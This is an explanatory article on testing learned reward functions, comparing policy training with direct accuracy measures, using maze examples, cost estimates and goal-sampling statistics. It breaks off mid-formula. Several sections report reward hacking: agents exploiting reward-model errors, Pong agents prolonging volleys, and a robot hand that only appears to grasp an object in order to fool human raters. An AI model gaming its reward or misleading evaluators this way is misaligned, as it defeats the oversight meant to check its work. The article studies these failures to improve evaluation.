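# Evaluating Learned Reward Functions: Training a Policy versus Measuring Reward Accuracy Directly

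## What a learned reward function is and the two ways to test it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The reward is easy to define for a video game, where it can be the score. Nobody has a formula for a well-folded shirt or a helpful answer, so for tasks like these researchers fit a function to data and use its output as the reward. This learned reward function can score states, actions, whole episodes or texts. Language model researchers usually call it a reward model.

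A learned reward function is fitted to data, so it can be wrong, and an agent trained on a wrong reward tends to learn the wrong behaviour. There are two ways to test the function. One is to train an agent on it and see what the agent does. The other is to run it on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with something already known, such as human labels.

### The basic terms, in a small maze

A simple example is a maze with three places: a hall, a blue room and a yellow room. It is a cut-down version of the mazes in which *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions* (Edwards, Sood and Isbell, 2017) tests learned rewards. Each place is a state. The agent starts in the hall, where it has two actions, walking into the blue room or into the yellow one. From the yellow room it can only walk back to the hall. The goal is the blue room, and entering it ends the episode, which makes it a terminal state.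 The true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, is 1 for entering the blue room and 0 for every other move.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards they collect, counting later rewards for less. This sum is the discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ is the reward for the second, and so on, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which creates a mild incentive to reach the reward sooner.

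In the maze, let γ be 0.9. The optimal policy is to walk straight into the blue room, which gives a return of 1. An agent that visits the yellow room first gets nothing for its first two moves and 0.9² = 0.81 for the third. An agent that moves back and forth between the hall and the yellow room forever gets 0. Regret is the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the policy trained on the learned reward, so a learned reward that produces this last agent has a regret of 1.

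### Where learned rewards come from

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan et al., 2025) sorts the human sources into demonstrations, preferences and goals. With demonstrations, an expert performs the task and an algorithm looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be the best choice, though many different rewards usually fit. With preferences, an annotator picks the better of two episodes. The standard model takes the probability of picking the first to be exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the summed rewards of the two episodes, and training adjusts the reward function to make the annotators' actual choices likely. Chatbot developers use this method widely, and *Robometer* (2026) applies it to robots. With goals, the designer supplies a picture or description of the finished job. Reward models can also learn from labelled episodes, and *RoboReward*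 (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) trained them on 45,000 robot episodes, each with a progress score from 1 to 5. The newest systems can do without robot data. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin et al., 2026) prompts a general vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to describe what the robot did in a video and then score that description against a written criterion of success.

### One task, many goals

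The maze reward above works only for the blue room, so sending the agent to the yellow room would require writing or learning a second reward. A goal-conditioned reward avoids this by taking the goal as an input. R(s, g) is the reward for being in state s when the goal is g. In its simplest form, it is 1 if s achieves g and 0 otherwise. An agent that starts far from the goal then gets a long run of zeros and has little to learn from, so designers often use a graded reward, such as minus the distance between s and g after a function has converted each to a vector.

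Edwards and colleagues built their reward function from two neural networks. One encodes a picture of the agent's state, the other encodes a picture of the goal, and the reward is the dot product of the two encodings. Training makes this product large for matching pairs and small for mismatched ones. The goal picture could come from outside the maze. In one version it was a hand sign for the first letter of the target room's colour, and in another it was the spectrogram (a picture of a sound) of a voice saying which room to go to.

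They also distinguish a task from its goals. Building furniture is a task, and a chair, a table and a bench are goals within it. Navigating a maze is a task with one goal per room. Each specific goal is called a goal instantiation. The reward function R stays fixed across all of them, and only the input g changes.

The number of goal instantiations depends heavily on the task. A maze with three rooms has three. The same researchers' second task was to play a given four-bar song on seven keys, which allows 7⁴ = 2,401 songs even if every note is a whole note. In current robot systems, g is often an instruction in plain English. The reward function of Memmel and colleagues takes a video and a sentence and returns a progress score between 0 and 1 for each moment of the video, and there is no list of all the sentences a user might type.

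### The two tests as procedures

Policy-training evaluation requires the learned reward, an environment to train in, a reinforcement learning algorithm with all its settings, and a separate measure of behaviour. That measure may be the true reward (in a benchmark, where the designers know it), a check for success, or human judgement. The evaluator fixes a goal, trains a policy on the learned reward, runs the trained policy for a number of episodes, and scores those episodes with the separate measure. The result is a measurement of the policy: its true return, its success rate, or how much training it needed. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method, where a rollout is one recorded run of a policy. In the maze, the evaluator trains an agent with the blue room as the goal, counts how often it ends up there, and then starts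 again for the yellow room.

Direct evaluation measures the reward function itself, without training a policy on it. The evaluator computes the learned reward for every item in a collection of states, episodes or texts, called the evaluation distribution, and compares each result with a reference answer. The reference can take several forms. Edwards and colleagues check whether a state's highest reward goes to the goal it matches, which they call goal retrieval accuracy. Lee and colleagues average the gap between predicted and labelled progress scores. Gleave and colleagues compute a distance, EPIC, between the learned reward and a reference reward.

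In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) call policy training the "indirect" test and reserve "direct" for comparison with the true reward function. They consider that comparison impossible in most real applications because nobody knows the true reward. The wider sense of "direct" used above includes tests that use labels, rankings and known goals in place of the true reward.

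### Why plain numerical error misleads

If the true reward is known, the obvious direct test is to find the gap between the learned and true rewards for every move in the maze, then average the gaps. The table shows this average for three learned rewards, as well as the return for each of the three routes described earlier under each reward.

| | True reward | Ten times larger | Shaped | 0.2 too high |
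|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to blue room | 1 | 10 | −4 | 1.2 |
| Hall to yellow room | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Yellow room to hall | 0 | 0 | −5.5 | 0.2 |
| **Average error** | 0 | 3 | 4.83 | 0.2 |
| Return: straight to blue | 1 | 10 | −4 | 1.2 |
| Return: yellow first, then blue | 0.81 | 8.1 | −4.19 | 1.35 |
| Return: back and forth forever | 0 | 0 | −5 | 2 |

The reward in the last column has by far the smallest error of the three, but it is the only one that trains the wrong behaviour. An agent maximizes this reward by walking back and forth forever.

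Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number and preserves their order, so the second column is harmless. The shaped column looks much worse, because it gives −4 for reaching the goal and +4 for walking away from it. These numbers come from assigning each state a potential Φ, here 5 for the hall, 10 for the yellow room and 0 for the blue room, and adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward for each move. The step into the blue room becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4, the step into the yellow room 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4, and the step back 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 10 = −5.5. The agent gets a bonus for entering the yellow room but loses it on leaving. Each round trip yields 4 − 0.9 × 5.5 = −0.95, and an endless series of round trips yields −0.95 / (1 − 0.81) = −5.

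This works for any potential. Over a run of T moves, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). Gleave and colleagues note that the first part approaches zero as the run gets longer, while the second depends only on where the agent starts, which the policy cannot change. In the maze, every route loses exactly 5. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other added term can make a bad policy optimal in some environment. Engineers deliberately use shaping to give an agent hints along the way. Memmel and colleagues, for example, treat their progress scores as a potential when they train on recorded robot data, so an action counts as good if the score is higher a few steps later.

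*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines potential shaping so that the potential of a terminal state must be 0. The last column of the table breaks this condition. Adding a constant c to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends, because it amounts to shaping with the potential c/(γ − 1) in every state, here −2. But the maze ends at the blue room, and a potential of −2 in that room doesn't cancel out of the return. An agent that collects 0.2 for every step then has a reason never to finish. A time limit can do similar damage. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gives the guarantee that shaping preserves optimal policies for tasks with an infinite horizon or an absorbing state (a state the agent cannot leave). If a time limit ends the episode after 50 steps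 and γ is 0.99, about 60% of the last state's potential is still in the return.

A learned reward can have a tiny error and still rank policies in exactly the wrong order. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the general case. If ε is a very small number, the rewards ε·R and −ε·R are almost equal numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders, whereas R and a large multiple of R are far apart but rank them identically. The paper also states precisely when two rewards rank every policy in a given environment the same way. They may differ by positive scaling, by potential shaping, and by shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. The last of these matters only where actions have random outcomes.

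This matters because the training data often cannot ensure that a learned reward has the same scale and shaping as the true one. Skalse and colleagues (2022) show that comparisons between whole episodes cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, provided the potential is equal in all starting states. Every episode in the maze starts in the hall, so an annotator's choices between complete routes would fit the true reward and the shaped column equally well, however many choices there were. A test by subtraction would then count this difference as an error, even though the training data could not have removed it. Comparisons between short fragments of episodes determine the reward values much more precisely, at least if annotators make errors in exactly the way the model assumes.

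Subtracting one reward from another is more reasonable when the labels fix the scale. Lee and colleagues can use average error because their reward is a single score per episode on a 1-to-5 scale shared by the annotators, which rules out shaping and leaves little room for rescaling. In other settings, a direct measure has to remove the harmless differences first or compare only the order of the rewards.

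A direct measure also depends on the evaluation distribution. It covers only the inputs that somebody chose to include, while training moves the agent towards whatever the reward scores highly, which may lie outside those inputs. Experimental results are mixed. In simulated robot tasks, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate rewards trained better policies, but Edwards and colleagues had a maze reward that matched states to goals almost perfectly and still trained a poor policy for one of the two goals they tried. The choice between the tests therefore depends on how well each predicts good behaviour, how much work it takes, and how many goals it can cover. An evaluator can train a policy for every goal when the goals are three rooms, but most goals will never get a training run when there are 2,401 songs or when a user can type any instruction.

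## Testing a reward by training a policy on it

Training a policy on a learned reward shows what behaviour the reward produces. But the policy also depends on the training algorithm and the environment, so it can fail with a correct reward or succeed with a wrong one. The choices made at each step of the procedure affect what an evaluator can conclude about the reward.

### The procedure and its choices

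The first step is to freeze the reward function so that it stays fixed while the new policy trains. Many reward-learning methods instead train the reward and a policy together and keep asking people to judge the policy's latest behaviour, which corrects errors in the reward as the policy begins to exploit them. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play video games this way. They found persistent reward hacking, where an agent collects reward by exploiting errors in the reward function, only when they froze the human feedback.

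The evaluator then chooses a training algorithm and its settings. Gleave and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. A learning rate that works for one reward may fail for the same reward multiplied by ten, because the multiplication changes the size of the updates even though it leaves the ranking of policies intact. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) therefore normalise their learned rewards before training on them, so that they can keep the same settings throughout.

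The result also depends on the training budget, which is the number of steps for which the policy trains. After too few steps the policy has not yet learned the task, and after too many it may be exploiting errors in the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct flawed reward functions, then trained new policies on them. These policies were close to optimal in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic tasks. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps than the correction process had used. An evaluator would therefore have approved this reward with a small budget but rejected it with a large one. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as in the correction process. This is reasonable advice for an engineer, but the approval then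 holds only for that budget.

Training also involves chance, so the evaluator repeats it with several random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the policy's initial weights. Gleave and colleagues ran nine seeds of a million steps each. An average over seeds can hide a serious failure. In one experiment with a frozen reward model in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), the policy exploited the model's errors badly in a single seed and its true performance collapsed, but the effect on the average over all seeds was small and not statistically significant. An evaluator who wants to know whether a reward is safe to train on should look at the worst run as well as the mean.

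The collapsed run also shows why the final score must come from something other than the learned reward. The policy's return according to the reward model rose far above any achievable true return, so the run would have looked like a great success by that measure.

Finally, if the true reward is available, the evaluator can train control policies on it with the same algorithm, budget and seeds. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) compares each new policy with one trained on the true reward and with the policy originally trained alongside the learned reward.

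### Good rewards that fail

A false negative occurs when the reward is right but the algorithm fails to find a good policy for it. The maze from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose that the episode ends after one move, and that the agent enters the blue room with probability p and the yellow room otherwise. Its expected reward is

p·r(blue) + (1 − p)·r(yellow)

Suppose also that training adjusts a single number θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of the expected reward with respect to θ, which determines how fast the policy improves, is then

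p(1 − p)·(r(blue) − r(yellow))

Under the true reward of 1 for blue and 0 for yellow, an agent that starts at p = 0.5 has a slope of 0.25. An agent that starts at p = 0.001 has a slope of about 0.001, so it learns 250 times more slowly from the same reward. The slope also shrinks as the two rewards get closer together. A reward of 0.01 for blue and 0 for yellow ranks the rooms correctly but gives a slope 100 times smaller than the true reward does.

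*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a more general result for language models. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the starting policy is likely to write, both the learned reward and the true reward rise slowly during training. A policy can therefore improve more slowly when trained on a more accurate reward model than on a less accurate one. The best reward model can also differ between starting policies, because a reward model that gives similar scores to one policy's outputs may give widely varying scores to another's.

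In the extreme case, the policy does not improve at all. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a run in which a language model failed every attempt at a hard task. The algorithm learned from differences between attempts at the same prompt, and there were none because all of them failed. The reward curve stayed flat from the first step. The model began to improve under the same set-up when the researchers started it on an easier task and worked up to harder ones. Anyone who judged the reward by the first run would have rejected it, even though the problem was the choice of tasks.

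Training a control policy on the true reward helps with some of these cases. If the control also fails, the cause is probably the algorithm or the training budget. If only the policy trained on the learned reward fails, the result is harder to interpret. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained PPO agents on the video game Breakout for ten million steps. The agents scored 360.3 with the true reward and 141.9 with a learned one. PPO can evidently learn the game, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the learned reward favours the wrong behaviour or favours the right behaviour in a way that is harder to learn. The difference may not matter to an engineer who has only this algorithm and budget, but it matters to someone who wants to train a stronger agent on the same reward later.

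### Wrong rewards that pass

The opposite error is a false positive, where a wrong reward happens to produce the right behaviour in the test environment. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward puts C above B:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Learned reward | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers here are illustrative. As long as the agent can reach A, a policy trained on the learned reward goes there and has zero regret. More seeds or a larger budget would not reveal the error, because the best policy never has to choose between B and C. If A is unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least, and misses the reward of 1 available at B. A direct test comparing B with C would have revealed the mistake.

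Policy training can also miss an error about risk. Gleave and colleagues constructed two rewards for a three-by-three grid, one of which includes a cliff with a penalty of 4. If every move goes where the agent intends, both rewards have the same optimal policy, so training a policy under those conditions could not distinguish them. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under the cliff reward takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to stay away from the edge.

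Michaud and colleagues found a false positive in a reward they had learned. Their agent moved around a small grid with a goal block in one of two corners, and the true reward was 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. They fitted a reward function to recordings of an expert. They then examined which pixels affected its output and came to suspect that it instead returned 0 if a goal block was visible after the move and 1 if none was. This rule agrees with the true reward on the expert's recordings, because the agent hides the block by standing on it. To test their suspicion, they made up new images. The function returned nearly 1 for an image with no goal and nearly 0 for an image with two goals, one of them covered by the agent.

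Policies trained on this reward did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a second environment with two goals, where the reward's outputs were very inaccurate. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail catastrophically if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, since the agent would fetch it. They did not test this, but the prediction is fairly safe given the rule they uncovered.

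A partial remedy is to train a second set of policies in a changed environment. This catches only the errors that the change exposes, so the evaluator still has to think of the right change.

### Why the policy trained alongside the reward is a weak test

Many papers on reward learning don't train a new policy on the final reward function, and instead report the performance of the policy that was trained alongside the reward. This takes less compute, but it doesn't test whether the final function can train a policy from scratch. The original policy learned from a series of reward functions, each of which only had to improve the policy's behaviour at that point in training. The final function may no longer provide the feedback that the policy learned from early on, which a new policy would need because it starts from random behaviour.

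Gleave and colleagues measured the difference in PointMaze, a simulated task where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. Two of their rewards came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward function to distinguish an expert's behaviour from that of a policy, called the generator, while training the generator on that reward. The table gives the true returns, where values closer to zero are better. Figures for new policies are averages over nine seeds.

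| Reward used for training | Generator | New policies | New policies, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to true reward values | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, sees states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, sees states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both AIRL rewards look as good as the true reward when judged by their generators, but new policies trained on them do very badly. PPO, the algorithm used to train those policies, cannot be the whole explanation, because it learned the task from the true reward and from the other two learned rewards. The AIRL rewards were not unlucky examples either, since the researchers trained each version of AIRL with five seeds and kept the best, which should have favoured it. However, the experiment covers only one task and one selected reward for each version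 of AIRL.

In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in simulated walking robots. They took rewards that a modern method had learned from expert demonstrations and trained new policies on them in the original environment. The four-legged Ant ended with a negative return, and three other robots stopped improving well below the best performance. They attribute this to modern methods training the policy only a little after each change to the reward, which saves a great deal of computation. Older methods trained a policy to completion each time, which checked that the current reward could produce good behaviour.

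Their remedies fit this explanation. They kept recordings of all past policies so that the reward function would not forget early behaviour. They also averaged five reward functions, each trained against a different policy, and occasionally restarted a policy from scratch. With these changes, new policies learned significantly better from the final reward, though training was still slow on some robots. They then sped it up by adding a shaping term optimised for fast learning. Since shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, the speedup shows that training had been slow partly because the reward was hard to learn from.

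### The relearning experiments

McKinney and colleagues studied the problem for rewards learned from preferences. In their terms, the sampler is the policy that supplies episodes during reward learning, and a relearner is a new policy trained on the frozen reward. Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot earns reward for running forward and loses a little for forceful movements. A program with access to the true reward supplied the preferences.

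Each reward-learning run used 2,000 comparisons. The researchers varied only how long the sampler trained, from one million to eight million total steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each, for 50 per setting. Longer training produced better samplers but worse relearners, so an evaluator who looked only at samplers would have ranked the settings in the wrong order.

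McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that a well-trained sampler supplies the wrong data. At eight million steps, most of the compared episodes showed a robot that already ran well, whereas at one million they covered the whole range from bad to good. A reward fitted to the eight-million-step data is therefore based on few examples of how a robot gets from stumbling to running, but a new policy starts out stumbling. The distribution of the data supports this hypothesis, but they did not test it separately.

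A second experiment examined the failure more closely in a 20-by-20 grid divided into an inside and an outside room, with reward for staying inside. The sampler spent most of its time inside, so the data contained little information about the outside room, and a neural network can give spuriously high rewards to states that are rare in its training data. Over 20 seeds, some relearners did much better than their samplers, while almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five reward networks as the reward, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The sampler's own performance hardly changed, so testing only the sampler would not have revealed the improvement.

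In this grid, the researchers calculated the relearner's policy directly from the reward function instead of training it by trial and error. The bad relearners must therefore be due to the rewards rather than a weak optimiser. This method is good for ruling out false negatives, but it works only in environments small enough to solve.

Relearning does not always fail. In a smaller grid, McKinney and colleagues found that longer sampler training did not significantly harm relearners. In the 2024 dynamics-aware study, new policies on a simulated two-legged walker usually did slightly worse than the ones trained together with the reward, but on a four-legged robot they did better for some amounts of feedback. The sampler's performance is thus an unreliable guide to the relearner's, which can be better or worse.

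### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Engineers who dislike the result of a training run often change the reward and try again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. This risks overfitting, where a reward outperforms the alternatives with the algorithm and settings used in the trials but does worse than them across the wider range that people might use later.

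Booth and colleagues tested this in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, it becomes thirsty at random, and its true score is the number of steps when it is not hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained ten agents on each of 5,196 reward functions, ranked the functions by the agents' true scores, and repeated this with different settings of the same algorithm. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between those for learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25.

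They then compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions. The six pairs of algorithms had tau values between −0.08 and 0.25. One function scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. When they repeated this comparison with 30 runs, the averages were roughly 139,000 and 15,000, judging by the midpoints of the reported intervals.

These correlations probably exaggerate how often a change of algorithm would lead to wrong final behaviour. The score adds up performance over the whole of training, so a reward ranks low if it teaches the right policy slowly. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is optimal. And people wrote these rewards by hand or chose the numbers from a list, whereas a learned reward comes from data. But the same thing can happen to a learned reward if its designer trains policies on several candidates and keeps the one that does best.

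In a second study, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and settings for the same task. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that worked much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's final choice scored 1,031 with DDQN, while a reward that person had discarded scored 138,092.

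The researchers also calculated the best policy for each submitted reward, which removes the effect of the training algorithm. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the intended behaviour. With them in opposite corners, only 14 did. The 11 rewards that worked only with adjacent corners are false positives of the kind described above, because they would have passed a test in that easy layout.

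The algorithm also matters for learned rewards. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the algorithm best suited to learning a reward may be a poor choice for training a new policy on it. It recommends PPO, which learns only from fresh experience, for learning the reward and soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience, for training the new policy. Gleave and colleagues used PPO for both steps, and McKinney and colleagues used soft actor-critic for both in HalfCheetah. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers do not yet know which of these choices matter most for an accurate evaluation. Until they do, a result from one algorithm is best treated as evidence about that algorithm and the reward together.

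### When human approval is both the lesson and the test

All the experiments so far measured the final policy with a true reward or score. Outside benchmarks, the final measure is often human judgement. Casper and colleagues point out that if human approval supplies the training data for the reward and also decides whether the policy is good, the same mistakes can occur in both the training data and the evaluation.

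In one case, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using human judgements of flat images. The policy learned to place the hand between the viewer and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The annotators could not see the difference, so the learned reward function gave this behaviour high reward. If the same people judged the trained policy from the same images, they would approve of it again. Training with more seeds or a better algorithm would not help.

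The final measure therefore needs information that was not in the reward's training data. For the robot hand, this could be a second camera angle or a check of whether the object leaves the table. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calls for independent outcome checks when a pretrained model supplies the reward. Such checks are harder to arrange for text, because a plausible error can mislead a second reader as easily as the first.

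### What training finds that a fixed set of inputs does not

Despite these problems, training a policy tends to reveal inputs that the reward function scores too highly, because the optimiser searches for high scores. A fixed collection of inputs is not guaranteed to include these cases, and the evaluator would have to guess them in advance.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example from the video game Pong. An agent was trained on a reward function fitted only to comparisons collected at the beginning of training. In some runs, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. The reward function had captured only part of the game. Agents early in training rarely produce such volleys, so a test on episodes from that stage would have contained few of them.

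*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows mathematically that a reward with low average error on existing data can still fail in this way. But a training run also covers only part of the possible inputs. Gleave and colleagues note that policy training can only predict how a reward will behave on the kinds of moves that occurred during the test. A run with the blue room as the goal mostly explores the inputs that matter for getting there, so an error that affects only the yellow room can easily remain hidden until somebody trains a policy to reach the yellow room.

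## What it costs to train a policy for every goal

The thorough way to find errors that affect only some goals is to train a policy for every goal. The cost of doing so is a product:

total cost = candidate rewards × goals × seeds × cost per run

People evaluate rewards to choose between them, so there are usually several candidates. Each pairing of a reward with a goal needs several training runs with different seeds, and control policies trained on the true reward add as many runs as another candidate would.

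Suppose an evaluator trains a policy for every combination of 8 candidate rewards, 50 goals and 5 seeds, which makes 2,000 runs. Suppose also that each run takes as long as training GT Sophy, an agent that races better than top human players in the video game Gran Turismo. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that a production version trains for about ten days on one A100, a data-centre GPU, and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The 2,000 runs would take 20,000 days, or about 55 years, on one such set of machines. Running them all at once would require 24,000 PlayStations. Controls for every goal and seed would add 250 runs, or almost seven years on one set of machines.

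### What one run costs

Some training runs use less compute than the ten-day example, and others use more. In *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of small navigation, planning and reasoning tasks, training PPO for two million steps takes about 4 GPU-hours per task. Language models take far more. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), one run on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters took 60 to 72 hours on four GPUs. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used up to 16,000 GPU-hours for each comparison run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and 100,000 for the longest run.

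Calculating the reward can take a large share of the compute used to train a policy. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes small chat assistants that trained by talking to a simulated user. Each run took about three days on eight GPUs. Two GPUs trained the assistant, two ran the simulated user, and four ran two language models that judged the conversations.

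| Type of run | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours for 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small decision-making task | 4 | 8,000 |
| Gran Turismo (consoles not counted) | 240 | 480,000 |
| Language model, 7–8 billion parameters | 240–288 | 480,000–576,000 |
| Chat assistant with simulated user and judges | 600 | 1.2 million |
| Long comparison run on maths problems | 16,000 | 32 million |

The GPUs differ between rows, so the comparison is rough. Still, a laboratory with 30 GPUs could finish the training in the first row in eleven days, while few organisations could pay for the training in the last row.

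The chat-assistant study compared eight simulated users, each with two starting models, which took 16 runs and about 10,000 GPU-hours. Running five seeds for each combination would have taken nearly 50,000. Early development and restarts after hardware failures brought the study's actual total to about 11,000. An evaluator who doesn't yet have working settings should expect a much larger overhead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models this way, puts the cost of developing a training recipe at 10 to 100 times that of the final few runs.

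Training on a physical robot is limited by the time of the robot and its operator. *ReWiND* (2025) describes a two-armed robot whose average success rate on five tasks rose from 12% to 68% with an hour of reinforcement learning. During training, a person reset the scene and marked successes. If every run took an hour, 2,000 runs would take that person a working year.

Researchers therefore tend to score many cases directly and train on very few. Lee and colleagues scored 22 models on their benchmark of robot episodes, but trained real-robot policies on two tasks with only two of those models, plus a control that used rewards from a human. Edwards and colleagues tested each reward directly on 5,000 state-goal pairs and trained policies for two goals per task. They introduced their direct measure because training for many goals might be intractable. Nine years later, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and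 Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, gave much the same reason for ranking 500 recorded episodes instead of training a policy on each learned reward. They still had to train a policy on the true reward to obtain those episodes, but they can reuse them to evaluate any number of candidate rewards.

### Training on a sample of goals

The simplest way to do fewer training runs is to train policies for only a random sample of goals and report the mean score. An evaluator with a fixed number of runs must then choose between sampling more goals and using more seeds per goal.

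Let G be the number of goals in the sample and S the number of seeds for each. Scores differ between goals, because some goals are harder or the reward is worse for them, and they differ between seeds by chance. Let σ_goal be the standard deviation between goals after averaging over many seeds, and σ_seed the standard deviation between seeds for the same goal. The variance of the mean score is

σ_goal²/G + σ_seed²/(G·S)

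The second term depends only on the total number of runs, G·S. The first term shrinks only when the sample includes more goals, because extra seeds only repeat the same goals. If every run takes the same amount of compute, one seed per goal therefore always gives the most precise mean for a given total. The table shows three ways to divide 20 runs between goals and seeds when the score is a success rate between 0 and 1, σ_goal is 0.3 and σ_seed is 0.2.

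| Goals | Seeds per goal | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.0045 + 0.002 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.009 + 0.002 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0225 + 0.002 | 0.16 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so with four goals, a measured success rate of 0.6 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

The formula applies when the sampled goals are a small part of a large set. If there are only 50 goals, the first term is multiplied by about 1 − G/50, and it reaches zero once the evaluator has trained on all of them. The formula also leaves out the work of setting up each goal. If each new goal needs its own scene and its own check for success, it can make sense to use fewer goals and repeat them.

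An evaluator comparing two rewards should use the same goals for both, so that a hard goal counts against both equally. Suppose the average scores of the two rewards on each goal have a correlation of 0.8. With 20 goals and one seed each, the standard error of the difference between their means is about 0.08 if both rewards are tested on the same goals and 0.11 if each is tested on its own sample of goals.

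With a single seed, a failed run could be due to the reward or to bad luck. A reasonable approach is to run one seed for every goal and then repeat the goals that failed with new seeds. The repeats help find the cause, but their scores should not replace the originals in the mean, since replacing only the failed scores would bias it upward.

Sampling goals works well for estimating an average but often misses rare failures. If the reward is broken for 5% of goals, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including none of them. The evaluator would need 59 goals for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even if policies succeed on all 20 sampled goals, the failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The sample mean is also unlikely to reveal the problem. If policies score 0.8 on most goals and 0 on the broken 5%, the true mean falls from 0.80 to 0.76, a drop of only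 half the standard error in the best row of the table.

These calculations also require a random sample, but researchers often have practical reasons to choose goals another way. In simulation, *ReWiND* scored rewards directly on 17 new tasks but trained policies on only eight, with three seeds each. Those eight were chosen because the pretrained policy already behaved reasonably on them. This avoids spending runs on policies that never get near the goal, but the resulting success rate of 79% may be too high for the other nine tasks. Scoring rewards directly takes little enough compute to cover the goals that get no training run.

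### Stopping the runs early

Shorter runs reduce the last factor in the product. In a search for new reward functions, Ma and colleagues cut training from 1,500 epochs to 300. The same fivefold cut would reduce the 55 years above to 11. Their agents had probably not converged, but they were usually good enough for choosing between rewards, and Ma and colleagues still used full-length runs for the final reward.

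The risk is that a reward that teaches quickly beats one that teaches better. Khatri and colleagues describe the progress of a run with the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

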